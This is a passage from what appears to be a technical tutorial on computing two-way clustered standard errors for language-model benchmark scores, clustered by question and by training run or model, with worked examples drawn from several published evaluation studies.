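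| Total | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0 | $A = 5$ |
| Total squared | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | $B = 2$ | |

The twelve squared deviations are 0.25 each, so $C = 3$. The estimated variance is $(5 + 2 - 3)/144 = 0.0278$, and the standard error is 0.167.

This is smaller than the 0.186 from clustering by question alone, even though allowing for more dependence should not shrink the error bar. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula is biased downward in small grids, and this grid is tiny.

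### Small-sample factors

Deviations from an observed average are slightly too small, because the average is computed from the same data. For clustered variances, the problem is worse when there are fewer clusters. With five runs, the variance clustered by run is on average only four fifths of its proper size. The usual correction multiplies a variance based on $G$ clusters by $G/(G-1)$. Regression software often also multiplies by $(n-1)/(n-k)$ for $n$ observations and $k$ coefficients, which equals 1 for a plain average.

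The three variances can be corrected in several ways. Cameron and colleagues describe two. The first gives each variance its own factor: $N/(N-1)$ for questions, $M/(M-1)$ for runs and $NM/(NM-1)$ for cells. They used this version in their own regressions, and MacKinnon and colleagues describe it as the usual practice. The second multiplies all three variances by the factor for the smaller dimension. Zeileis, Köll and Graham (2020) document a third version in *Various Versatile Variances*, their article on the R package `sandwich`. This version leaves the cell term uncorrected when each cell has one observation. They note that small-sample adjustments are a common source of confusion when two programs disagree.

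Separate factors don't fully remove the bias in a benchmark grid. All the runs answer the same questions, so the question parts cancel when we compare one run's total with another's. The variance clustered by run therefore leaves out the question parts of the individual scores. They are counted only once, in the variance clustered by question, but the cell term still subtracts them. The same happens to the run parts, which cancel when we compare questions. On average the estimate falls short by about $(\sigma^2_Q + \sigma^2_R)/NM$. In the 500-by-5 example this is 15% of the true variance, and the standard error would typically be 1.92 instead of 2.08.

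The analysis of variance offers an estimator without this bias. It uses three mean squares, which come from the same sums as before:

$$MS_Q = \frac{A/M}{N-1}, \qquad MS_R = \frac{B/N}{M-1}, \qquad MS_E = \frac{C - A/M - B/N}{(N-1)(M-1)}.$$

Their expected values are $\sigma^2_E + M\sigma^2_Q$, $\sigma^2_E + N\sigma^2_R$ and $\sigma^2_E$. It follows that

$$\hat{V}_{MS} = \frac{MS_Q + MS_R - MS_E}{NM}$$

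has exactly the right expected value in any complete grid. Again we add two terms and subtract one, but the subtracted term now contains only the remainder. The mean squares also give estimates of the parts themselves: $MS_E$ for $\sigma^2_E$, $(MS_Q - MS_E)/M$ for $\sigma^2_Q$ and $(MS_R - MS_E)/N$ for $\sigma^2_R$.

The next table compares the versions. For the small grid, it shows the quantity to divide by 144 before taking the square root. The last column shows, in points, the square root of the average variance estimate over many repetitions of the 500-by-5 experiment.

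| Version | Small grid, sum | Small grid, SE | 500 by 5, typical SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factors | 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 | 0.167 | 1.86 |
| Separate factors | 6.67 + 3 − 3.27 = 6.39 | 0.211 | 1.92 |
| Separate factors, none for cells | 6.67 + 3 − 3 = 6.67 | 0.215 | 1.92 |
| One factor, $M/(M-1)$ | 1.5 × 4 = 6 | 0.204 | 2.08 |
| Mean squares | 8 | 0.236 | 2.08 |

The default settings in `sandwich` correspond to the separate factors, so it should return 0.211 for the small grid. The single factor does well in the 500-by-5 example because questions greatly outnumber runs, as they do in most benchmarks. In that case the formula loses about $1/M$ of the question term, and multiplying by $M/(M-1)$ restores it. In the small grid, questions barely outnumber runs, so the correction matches the loss poorly.

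For the plain average of a complete grid, the mean squares are the better choice. The differences become negligible with many runs, but few studies train that many. Anyone reporting a two-way standard error should state which factors the software applied.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses mean squares to split the variance in a grid of language model scores. Models from several providers each score the same set of calls on a range of constructs, so calls take the place of questions and providers take the place of runs. The paper notes that in such a balanced grid, mean squares give the same estimates as restricted maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a random-effects model. (The two can differ if a mean-square estimate of a variance is negative, since most software for such models doesn't allow negative variances.) On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a model's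 scores came from differences between the calls. The rest came from systematic differences between providers and from residual variation.

### The regression version

Researchers often want to estimate more than an average, such as how accuracy changes with question length, or to include runs that didn't answer every question. They usually use a regression for this, and the formula for the two-way clustered variance needs little change.

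Let $x_{ij}$ be the column of explanatory variables for one score, including a constant, and $\hat{u}_{ij}$ the residual, meaning the actual score minus the fitted one. Stack the explanatory variables into a matrix $X$, and write $g_{ij} = x_{ij}\hat{u}_{ij}$. The estimated variance matrix of the coefficients is

$$\hat{V} = (X^\top X)^{-1}\,\hat{B}\,(X^\top X)^{-1},$$

$$\hat{B} = \sum_i g_{i\cdot}\,g_{i\cdot}^\top + \sum_j g_{\cdot j}\,g_{\cdot j}^\top - \sum_{i,j} g_{ij}\,g_{ij}^\top,$$

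where $g_{i\cdot}$ is the sum of $g_{ij}$ over question $i$'s row and $g_{\cdot j}$ is the sum over run $j$'s column. Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator, with $\hat{B}$ as the filling. If the only explanatory variable is the constant, $X^\top X$ is just $NM$ and $g_{ij}$ is the deviation $e_{ij}$, so the formula reduces to the one for the average.

Any program that computes one-way clustered variances can be used to compute the two-way clustered variance. The analyst fits the regression, computes the variance matrix clustered by question, then by run, then by question-run cell, and combines the three matrices as before. The coefficients are the same each time. The procedure is also the same for logistic regression, which models the probability of a right answer, with the residual equal to the score minus the predicted probability.

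Which kind of clustering matters most depends on the coefficient. A strong run raises its scores on long and short questions alike, so in a complete grid the run effects cancel out of the coefficient for question length. In one of Cameron and colleagues' simulations, the errors depended on both groupings but an explanatory variable was correlated only within the first. Clustering by the first grouping alone was enough for that variable's coefficient, but it would not have been if the variable had been even slightly correlated within the second grouping too. The cancellation also fails if question length affects some runs' scores more than others'. Two-way clustering allows for this even if the analyst did not anticipate it.

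A random-effects model is the main alternative. It assumes a particular structure for the dependence, typically that all pairs sharing a question have one covariance and all pairs sharing a run have another. Cameron and colleagues found that the model worked very well on data simulated from it, even with few clusters. When the size of the errors also depended on the explanatory variables, tests based on the model rejected true hypotheses at least 8.5% of the time instead of 5%, even with 100 clusters in each dimension. With that many clusters, the two-way clustered test rejected them 6% to 7% of the time.

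*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for questions grouped in passages. A model with one random effect per passage agrees, on average, with Miller's clustered formula if every passage has the same covariance between its questions. If some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, the model applies a single pooled covariance to all of them, while the clustered formula still estimates the right total. A large gap between the two results is a sign that passages differ in this way.

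### Several answers per cell

Suppose each run answers each question $K$ times. Only the answer noise in the remainder shrinks with $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_Q}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_I}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_A}{NMK}.$$

If every cell has the same number of answers, the simplest method is to average them within each cell and apply the formulas above to the averages. Using the individual answers gives the same result if the subtracted term uses the squared total of each cell. Subtracting the squares of individual answers instead would count pairs of different answers from the same cell twice.

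Repeated answers could lower the standard error in the 500-by-5 example only from 2.08 to 2.00, even if the whole remainder were answer noise and infinitely many repeats removed it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured a related limit by running fixed models repeatedly on a code benchmark. The correlation between two attempts at the same task was between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. For a claim about such a model on new tasks, going from one attempt per task to unlimited attempts would therefore cut the standard error by between 3% and 23%.

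It's also a mistake to cluster only by cell, because that accounts for the repeated answers but treats different cells as independent. Cameron and colleagues demonstrated the problem with earnings data for 1.36 million women in 50 US states over 21 years. They randomly assigned a made-up policy to states and years and tested whether it affected earnings. Without clustering, 93% of the tests gave false positives. Clustering by the 1,050 state–year cells worked less well than clustering by state, and every one-way method had a false positive rate above 17%. Two-way clustering reduced the rate to 8.9%.

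When cells contain different numbers of answers and cell size is related to the outcome, an average over all observations and an average over cells estimate different quantities, as Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018) point out in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*. For example, suppose a model solves an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 30% of the time, and the testing software makes 5 attempts at the easy question and 20 at the hard one. The expected pooled accuracy is 42%, while the average over the two questions is 60%. Benchmark accuracy normally means the average over questions, so it is safer to average within cells first.

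Some cells may be empty, for instance because a run crashed partway through. The estimator still works if we sum over only the filled cells and replace $NM$ with their number. The mean-square formulas no longer apply, because they require every run to have answered the same questions.

### Questions that share a passage

If questions are grouped by passage, the passage replaces the question as the cluster. The first sum then uses each passage's total deviation over all its questions and all runs. The sum over runs does not change.

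The subtracted term has to change too, which is easy to overlook. Two different questions about the same passage, answered by the same run, are counted as a pair in both of the sums that we add. The overlap therefore consists of whole passage–run blocks instead of single cells, so the subtracted term must add up the deviations within each block before squaring.

In the small grid, let questions 1 and 2 share one passage and questions 3 and 4 another. The passage totals are 2 and −2, so their squares sum to 8. The run totals still contribute 2. The six passage–run blocks have totals of 1, 1 and 0 for the first passage and 0, −1 and −1 for the second, and their squares sum to 4. Without small-sample factors, the standard error is $\sqrt{(8 + 2 - 4)/144} = 0.204$. Code that subtracts the single cells instead will return 0.220. (Two passages are far too few for a real analysis.)

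### When the subtraction gives a negative number

When $C$ is larger than $A + B$, the estimated variance is negative and gives no standard error. This happened in the earlier two-by-two grid, where each model solved only its own question. According to Cameron and colleagues, negative estimates are infrequent and arise mainly when there are very few clusters and little real need to cluster both ways. Separate small-sample factors make them less likely because they enlarge $C$, the subtracted term, the least, while a common factor can't change the sign. The mean-square version can also be negative.

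Software may hide a negative variance. Stata has a built-in adjustment from version 18 onwards, and `sandwich` has an optional one, that replaces negative eigenvalues of the variance matrix with zero. For a single average, this turns a negative variance into a standard error of zero, so the result looks perfectly precise when the calculation has failed. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that an estimate can also land just above zero by chance, which produces a huge test statistic and no error message. A quick safeguard is to print the three variances separately and compare the two-way result with the larger of the one-way results. If the two-way result is smaller, it is probably too small. One possible repair is to leave out the subtraction, which in the 500-by-5 example would typically give a standard error of 2.15 points, not far above the true 2.08.

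## Comparing recipes or models on the same questions

Most benchmark results are comparisons. A team changes its training data, for example, and wants to know whether the new recipe beats the old one. If both recipes answer the same questions, the team can get the right standard error by applying the two-way formula to the differences between scores.

### A grid of differences

Call the old recipe A and the new one B, and train each five times. Pair the first run of A with the first run of B, the second with the second, and so on, then subtract:

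$$D_{ij} = Y^B_{ij} - Y^A_{ij}.$$

Each row of this new grid is still a question, and each column is now a pair of runs. The average of the grid is the gap between the recipes. The question part of the difference is B's gain on question $i$ minus its average gain, and the run part is the gap in pair $j$ minus the average gap. All the formulas for a single recipe, including the version with mean squares, apply with $D_{ij}$ in place of $Y_{ij}$.

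Subtracting removes whatever the two scores have in common, which is mostly the difficulty of the question:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q^B_i - Q^A_i) = \sigma^2_{Q,A} + \sigma^2_{Q,B} - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Q^A_i, Q^B_i).$$

In the example with 500 questions and five runs, $\sigma^2_Q$ was 0.16. If B has the same variances as A and the two recipes answered separate sets of questions, the question variance of the gap would be 0.32. On shared questions it is only 0.02 if the two sets of question parts have a correlation of 0.94. The run parts don't cancel if the runs are independent, so their variances add up to 0.0008. The remainders don't cancel either and come to about 0.16. The variance of the gap is then

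$$\frac{0.02}{500} + \frac{0.0008}{5} + \frac{0.16}{2{,}500} = 0.000264,$$

and the standard error is 1.62 points. With separate sets of questions it would be 2.94. The run term makes up 61% of the variance of the gap, compared with 19% of the variance of a single recipe's average.

| Treatment of the 2,500 differences | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| All independent | 0.85 |
| Clustered by question only | 1.02 |
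| Clustered by run only | 1.50 |
| Clustered both ways | 1.62 |

Clustering by question alone gave nearly the right standard error for a single recipe, but it misses most of the error in a comparison, where clustering by run alone comes close. Doubling the number of runs would lower the comparison's standard error to 1.23 points, while doubling the number of questions would lower it only to 1.46.

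The usual paired test averages each recipe's scores for each question, takes the differences and computes an ordinary standard error from them. This is the same as clustering by question, so it gives 1.02 points. If B beats A by 2.5 points, the paired test gives a p-value of 0.014, meaning that a gap this large would occur by chance 1.4% of the time if the recipes were equally good on average. With the two-way standard error, the p-value is 0.12. When the recipes really are equal, the paired test finds a significant difference about 22% of the time instead of 5%. (These figures use the normal distribution, which is too optimistic with five runs.)

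Many comparisons use one run per recipe. In the example, the true standard error would then be 3.41 points, but the paired test would give 1.90. In the Greek reasoning experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that training added roughly twice as much variation as the sampling error papers usually report.

The paired test is still correct for a claim about the trained models themselves. Its advantage over an unpaired test depends on how similar the models are. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, six small open models answer the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Pairing lowered the standard error of a gap between two models from about 1.57 points to 1.28, which cut the variance by a third. The models scored only 24% to 29%, so many of their right answers were probably lucky guesses, and pairing doesn't cancel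 the noise from guessing.

Comparing many models at once raises the risk of a false positive. In the same data, five of the 15 possible pairs differed significantly, but only three did after a correction for the number of tests. In a simulation of four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one significant difference 19% of the time. Two-way clustering doesn't correct for the number of tests, so a study that compares many recipes needs both corrections.

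Reveron-Fonseca points out that when two designs of game-playing agent face a fixed set of maps, the maps' shared difficulty drops out of the comparison. If one design gains more on some maps than on others, that variation does not cancel. It belongs to the question part of the difference, and a claim about new maps has to include it. The study's later tests use one number per training seed, the average gap over 64 maps that no agent had seen before. This is equivalent to clustering by run, so the results generalize to new seeds but not to a new set of maps.

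If the recipes are nearly equivalent, subtracting their scores may leave both the question and run parts of the difference close to zero, and the normal approximation can then fail.

### Shared seeds and independent seeds

The example assumed that run 1 of A has nothing in common with run 1 of B. If the two runs share some of their randomness, part of the run variation cancels as well. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general result for $M$ seeds:

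$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{paired}) = \mathrm{Var}(\text{independent}) - \frac{2}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{score of A},\ \text{score of B}),$$

where the covariance is between the scores of two runs with the same seed. A correlation of 0.5 between paired run parts would lower the standard error in the example from 1.62 to 1.36 points, and a correlation of 0.9 would lower it to 1.10. A negative correlation would raise it.

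Sharma measured these correlations in a simulated economy where a learning algorithm sets tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the outcome and the goal of the policy. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval ran from 0.027 to 0.052 when the analysis paired the runs by seed, and from −0.018 to 0.097 when it treated the same 44 runs as independent.

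Correlations this high may be unusual. Sharma suggests that the algorithm settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that adding a basic income changes only the details. The seed also controls random events in the simulated economy. Giving two language models the same seed correlates their results much less if the models have different architectures or training data, because the same random numbers then initialize different weights or select different examples. Pairing is more likely to help when both recipes start from the same intermediate model, such as when B is A plus an extra stage of training.

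If the runs are independent, pairing run 1 with run 1 is arbitrary. The standard error is still valid, but another pairing would give a slightly different one, and the run variance rests on five differences when there are ten separate runs to learn from. It's better to keep the runs separate. With $M_A$ runs of A and $M_B$ of B, the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{Q,D}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{R,A}}{M_A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{R,B}}{M_B} + \frac{\sigma^2_{E,A}}{N M_A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{E,B}}{N M_B},$$

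where $\sigma^2_{Q,D}$ is the question variance of the difference. The recipes no longer need the same number of runs. A regression estimates this directly: put all the scores in one column, regress them on an indicator for recipe B, and cluster by question and by training run. If the seeds really are shared, the two runs with the same seed should go into one cluster.

### Twenty-five BERTs

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) was an early and unusually thorough attempt to cover both kinds of variation. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and hundreds of papers had drawn conclusions from the single published copy. The MultiBERTs project trained it from scratch 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training data. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. The runs usually scored about the same on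 standard tests, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky sentences spanned nearly 20 points.

To analyze such data, the project introduced the Multi-Bootstrap. A bootstrap imitates repeats of an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected. This version works as follows:

1. Arrange the results in a grid with test examples as rows and training runs as columns.
2. Draw as many rows as the grid has, at random and with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all.
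3. Do the same with the columns, in a separate draw.
4. Compute the metric for each drawn run on the drawn examples, then average over the runs.
5. Repeat this many times (the study used 1,000). The spread of the averages estimates the standard error.

To compare two recipes, the method uses the same draw of examples for both in each repeat and computes the gap between the recipes. If the recipes share their pretraining runs, it also uses the same draw of runs for both; otherwise it draws runs separately for each. The one-sided p-value is the share of repeats in which the gap has the wrong sign. If each pretraining run has been fine-tuned several times, the method first averages over the fine-tuned copies.

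The main application was a test of gender bias, in which BERT had to work out whom a pronoun refers to in sentences about 60 occupations, such as doctor and nurse. The measure of bias was the correlation between the model's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and US employment statistics. A lower correlation means less bias. It varied from 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 runs, so a study of only one run could have found little bias or a lot.

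The treatment was training on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. One version continued training each of the 25 models on this text, which gives a paired comparison with the originals. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001). A second version, which took more compute, trained 25 new models on the altered text from the start. These models averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the continued-training models in the same analysis. The two groups of runs are independent, so the comparison between them was unpaired. The researchers ran this unpaired comparison three times, changing only what the bootstrap resampled.

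| Resampled | Gap in bias correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Resampling only the runs gives strong evidence that training from the start reduces bias further on these 60 occupations. The evidence for occupations in general is weak, even with 50 training runs. If the resampled gaps are roughly normal, the p-values correspond to standard errors of about 0.057, 0.027 and 0.042, so the small number of occupations was a bigger source of error than the number of runs. The runs were the bigger source of error in the 500-by-5 example, which had far more questions than the 60 occupations here and far fewer runs than the 25 here.

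Sellam and colleagues prove that the Multi-Bootstrap works in large samples, assuming that scores have finite variance and that the numbers of runs and test examples both grow without limit in a fixed proportion. The proof therefore offers little reassurance about a study with five runs, however many questions it has, and it doesn't show how quickly the approximation improves. It also covers only metrics that are averages over examples. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for other well-behaved metrics, and the bias correlation would have to be one of these.

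One of their smaller results shows the problem with using few runs. They compared BERT after one million and two million training steps, using five runs, each with checkpoints at both. Accuracy on one language test rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, with a p-value below 0.001. But if all five runs improve, resampling them can never produce a decline. Even if half of all runs got worse with more training, five out of five would improve by chance once in 32 tries. Five runs therefore can't support a p-value below 0.001, though the improvement may well be real.

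The Multi-Bootstrap can also overstate the standard error in a moderately sized grid, because it counts the remainder about three times, once when resampling questions, once when resampling runs, and once more when resampling both together. The theorem still holds, since the remainder becomes negligible in a large grid. But for the differences in the 500-by-5 example, the method would typically give a standard error of 1.83 points instead of 1.62, even though resampling only five runs understates the part due to runs.

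Sellam and colleagues also compared their models with the original BERT. Only one copy of it exists, so the method treats the baseline as fixed. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the new models were better by 1.9 to 2.9 points. This result is about the released copy, so the difference could reflect a better training procedure or an unlucky original run.

### Regressions over many models

Researchers who test dozens of models often want to explain the scores. They might ask whether long questions are harder, whether open models do worse than closed ones, or whether a change to the prompt lowers accuracy. A regression can estimate all three effects from one grid of scores, but a different part of the variance limits the precision of each estimate.

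| Explanatory variable | Example | What limits precision | What cancels in a complete grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait of questions | Length | Differences in difficulty between questions of the same length | Each model's general ability |
| Trait of models | Open or closed | Differences in ability between models of the same kind | Each question's general difficulty |
| Treatment varied within both | A change to the prompt | Differences between questions, and between models, in the size of the effect | General ability and general difficulty |

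Suppose half of 500 questions are long and half are short. The effect of length is a difference between two averages of 250 questions, so its variance includes $4\sigma^2_Q/N$. With $\sigma^2_Q = 0.16$, the standard error is at least 3.6 points, however many models are tested. Similarly, if a study compares 20 open models with 20 closed ones and ability has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group, the standard error is at least 3.2 points, even with a million questions. Clustering only by question would leave out this variation between models.

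The number of models is usually a tighter limit than the number of questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, treats models as clusters for this reason. It warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. It applies this to any ranking of models, which is too broad, because clustering by question is enough for a claim about only the named models.

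For a treatment varied within both, let $\tau^2_Q$ be the variance of its effect between questions and $\tau^2_M$ the variance between models. The variance of the estimated effect is approximately

$$\frac{\tau^2_Q}{N} + \frac{\tau^2_M}{M} + \text{a remainder that shrinks with } NM.$$

This has the same form as the variance of a gap between two recipes because the treated and untreated versions of a question also form a pair.

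Many papers add fixed effects, which give every question and every model its own intercept. These remove general difficulty and general ability from the residuals. If the grid is incomplete, they also prevent distortion of the estimate when, for example, stronger models answer harder questions. Question fixed effects can't be combined with a question trait such as length, because the intercepts already absorb everything the trait could explain. The same applies to model fixed effects and model traits. Clustering is still necessary with fixed effects because they don't remove $\tau^2_Q$ or $\tau^2_M$. For example, a treatment can still hurt some models much more than others after each model has its own intercept.

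*Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) is typical of current practice. Its regression has fixed effects for models and test items, and clusters the standard errors by item alone. Asking for a response in Spanish instead of English lowered the success rate by 10.8 points, and asking for Chinese lowered it by 11.3. The standard errors are appropriate for generalizing to new items given to the same models. They don't account for variation between models in how much the response language matters, so they may be too small for a claim about language models in general.

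### A misleading passage in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) is an unusually clean example of a treatment that varies within both problems and models. It uses 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and a second version of each with an irrelevant passage added. Each version appears both with and without a request to explain the answer. Thirty-eight models attempted all four variants of every problem five times, producing 45,402 scored answers.

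The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points. The standard error was 2.67 points when clustered by problem and by model, and 2.56 when clustered by problem alone. The effect is more than four standard errors from zero either way, so two-way clustering didn't change the conclusion.

The small difference implies that variation between models adds only about 8% to the variance of the estimate. The passage hurt 37 of the 38 models, and the standard deviation of its effect is roughly 5 points between models and 20 points between problems. Adding problems would therefore have improved precision much more than adding models. Clustering by problem alone worked because the models reacted so similarly, which nobody could have known without checking.

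As expected in a nearly complete grid, adding a fixed effect for each problem left the study's standard error at 2.67 points, even though the share of variance that the regression explained rose from about 10% to 38%. Each problem appears equally often with and without the passage, so its difficulty had already canceled out of the comparison. An ordinary standard error, which treats all the answers as independent, would have been about 0.4 points, roughly a seventh of the clustered one.

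The evidence is weaker for traits of models. Akimitsu found no detectable difference in the passage's effect between models that reason by default and models with no reasoning mode. But only five models had no reasoning mode, and the standard error of the difference was 3.0 points, so the true difference could easily be as large as 5 points. The standard error also treats each model as a separate cluster, so it is somewhat too small if models from one developer react alike.

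### Political profiles and survey questions

Two-way clustering made far more difference to the standard errors in a study of political bias. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models shift their political opinions toward those of the user. In one experiment, they put a short description of the user before a survey question. They combined three ideologies with various races, genders, ages and levels of education to make 2,700 profiles, and paired these with 116 questions from national election surveys, giving each model up to 313,200 prompts.

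The researchers analyzed eight models separately, so the dimensions of each grid are questions and profiles, not models or training runs. Their main regressions used ordinary standard errors. With about 300,000 answers per model, nearly everything was significant, and the 95% intervals for the effect of ideology extended only about 0.01 on either side of the estimate on a five-point scale.

Clustering by question and profile widened the standard errors by a median factor of 2.8, and by a factor of 8 to 19 for ideology. All 16 coefficients for ideology, the main finding, remained significant (p < 0.001) because the effects were large. Users described as liberal and conservative got answers that differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points on average, depending on the model. The smaller findings were less robust. Of the 176 coefficients in total, 28 lost significance (18 for race, six for age and four for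 education), and one for age became significant.

The standard error for ideology may have increased so much because the effect of ideology differs between survey questions. For example, telling a model that the user is conservative may change its answer about gun control much more than its answer about hospital funding. In that case $\tau^2_Q$ is large, and its contribution depends on the number of questions, which is 116, so adding profiles would not reduce it. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the repeated profiles, since every answer to a given profile shares the same ideology. That explanation is less likely because those answers also share the same race and age, yet most standard errors increased far less.

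The 116 questions may be too many clusters, because they cover only ten political topics and ideology may have similar effects on questions about the same topic. The researchers clustered by topic in a separate experiment on politically loaded wording, where 38 of 40 effects remained significant and the other two were among the smallest. They did not report the ideology results clustered by topic. The direction of those effects is consistent across all eight models and would probably hold, but the error bars could widen again.

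## How large the variance parts are, and how many runs and questions to use

The examples so far assume that scores from training runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 points. Published measurements range from a few tenths of a point to about 7 points. The number of runs a study needs depends on this standard deviation, on how much the questions vary, and on what training and testing cost.

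### Measured differences between runs

Few teams can afford to train a model many times, so most measurements use three to ten runs. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of how to clean web pages for training data, pretrained a small model five times on its own data and five times on data from a rival method. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that starts with strings of artificial symbols. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains models on the consensus of their own answers. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents try to improve a model in several subjects at once.

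| Study | Training | Runs | Benchmark | SD between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReScraper* | Pretraining, 400M parameters | 5 for each of 2 recipes | Core, a combined score | 0.39 and 0.36 |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | Pretraining, 3B | 3 | Average of several tasks | 0.25 |
| *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* | Self-distillation | 3 | Competition mathematics | 0.3 |
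| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | Further training by agents, 4B | 3 | Five subjects, separately | 0.7 to 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning, 35B | 3 | Greek reasoning | 4.4 |

The agents in *ParetoRSI-Gym* may have trained differently each time, in which case its figures include more than the seed.

Averages over many tasks tend to vary less, because random highs and lows on single tasks partly cancel. In the study of artificial symbols, the three baseline runs differed by at most 0.5 points on the average score but by 1.6 points on BLiMP, a grammar test. The gain from the symbols on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single pair of runs could have made the symbols look either harmful or helpful. The three gains on the average score were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. For *ReScraper*, five runs per recipe were more than enough, because its worst run beat the competing recipe's best and the gap of 1.2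 points between the means was about three times the standard deviation between runs.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at each size was mostly consistent across runs, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in training error and finished with unusually low scores. One of the three Greek fine-tuning runs also did much worse than the others. A standard deviation describes such recipes poorly, since most runs are nearly alike and an occasional one fails. If each run has a 20% chance of failing, a study with five runs has a 33% chance of containing no failures.

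*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that scores on most benchmarks differed widely between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, were fairly stable. Scores still varied substantially when the order of the training data was fixed and only the initial weights differed.

### Better runs and luckier runs

A run can score well because it is a better model or because it happens to suit these particular questions. The raw spread between runs mixes the two. On a set of $N$ questions, the expected variance between the runs' scores is

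$$\sigma^2_R + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{N}.$$

In the 500-by-5 example, the run parts have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the standard deviation of the scores would be about 2.4 points, or 3.5 with only 100 questions. The mean-square estimate of $\sigma^2_R$ given earlier removes the second term.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, made this separation with unusual precision by training an image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.149 points. Jordan then calculated what the spread would be if all runs were equally good and their errors on different images were independent. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ right, the variance would be

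$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i),$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The small excess implies that true accuracy varied by only about 0.03 points between runs. A second check used two halves of the test set. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking the luckiest seed would have gained almost nothing.

This doesn't hold for every training recipe. After much shorter training, the classifier's scores had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors, so most of the spread came from real differences between runs. Jordan also found real differences between fine-tuned copies of the larger version of BERT.

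The formula for independent errors never gives a larger value than the ordinary standard error, which provides a rough test when only summary figures are available. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times, changing only the initial weights. The table compares their standard deviations between runs with the ordinary standard errors implied by their 95% intervals. Both are averages over 21 stages of training.

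| Benchmark | Questions | SD between runs | Ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Luck with individual questions could explain all of the spread on the first four benchmarks. On the last three, the spread probably also reflects either some runs being better overall or a run's errors coming in groups. The models scored barely above guessing on MMLU, and a guessing model may favor one answer letter. When the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the standard deviation on MMLU fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

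Wang reached a similar result by testing pairs of models that differed only in training seed. More pairs differed significantly than expected by chance on Natural Questions, and fewer than expected on HellaSwag.

Errors also came in groups in the Greek experiment, where the standard deviation was 4.4 points but would have been less than 2 if errors were independent. In one case, Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed only the seed, and the share of true statements that the model labeled "true" fell from 84.7% to 17.3%. The model now labeled many of them "unknown", so a single shift in its behavior had changed its answers to a whole class of questions.

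Runs with similar scores can still have different answers to many questions. In van der Wal and colleagues' data, the agreement between two runs' answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This kind of multiple-choice scoring does not sample answers randomly, so the disagreement is run-by-question interaction.

### How much of the rest is answer noise

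Wang measured the remaining variance by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two fixed models, the uncertainty in the gap between their scores comes from noise in their answers and from variation in the gap across questions. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical standard error of the gap between two closely related models was 1.9 points with one answer per task. Removing all the answer noise would reduce it to 0.22 points, so answer noise made up about 99% of the variance.

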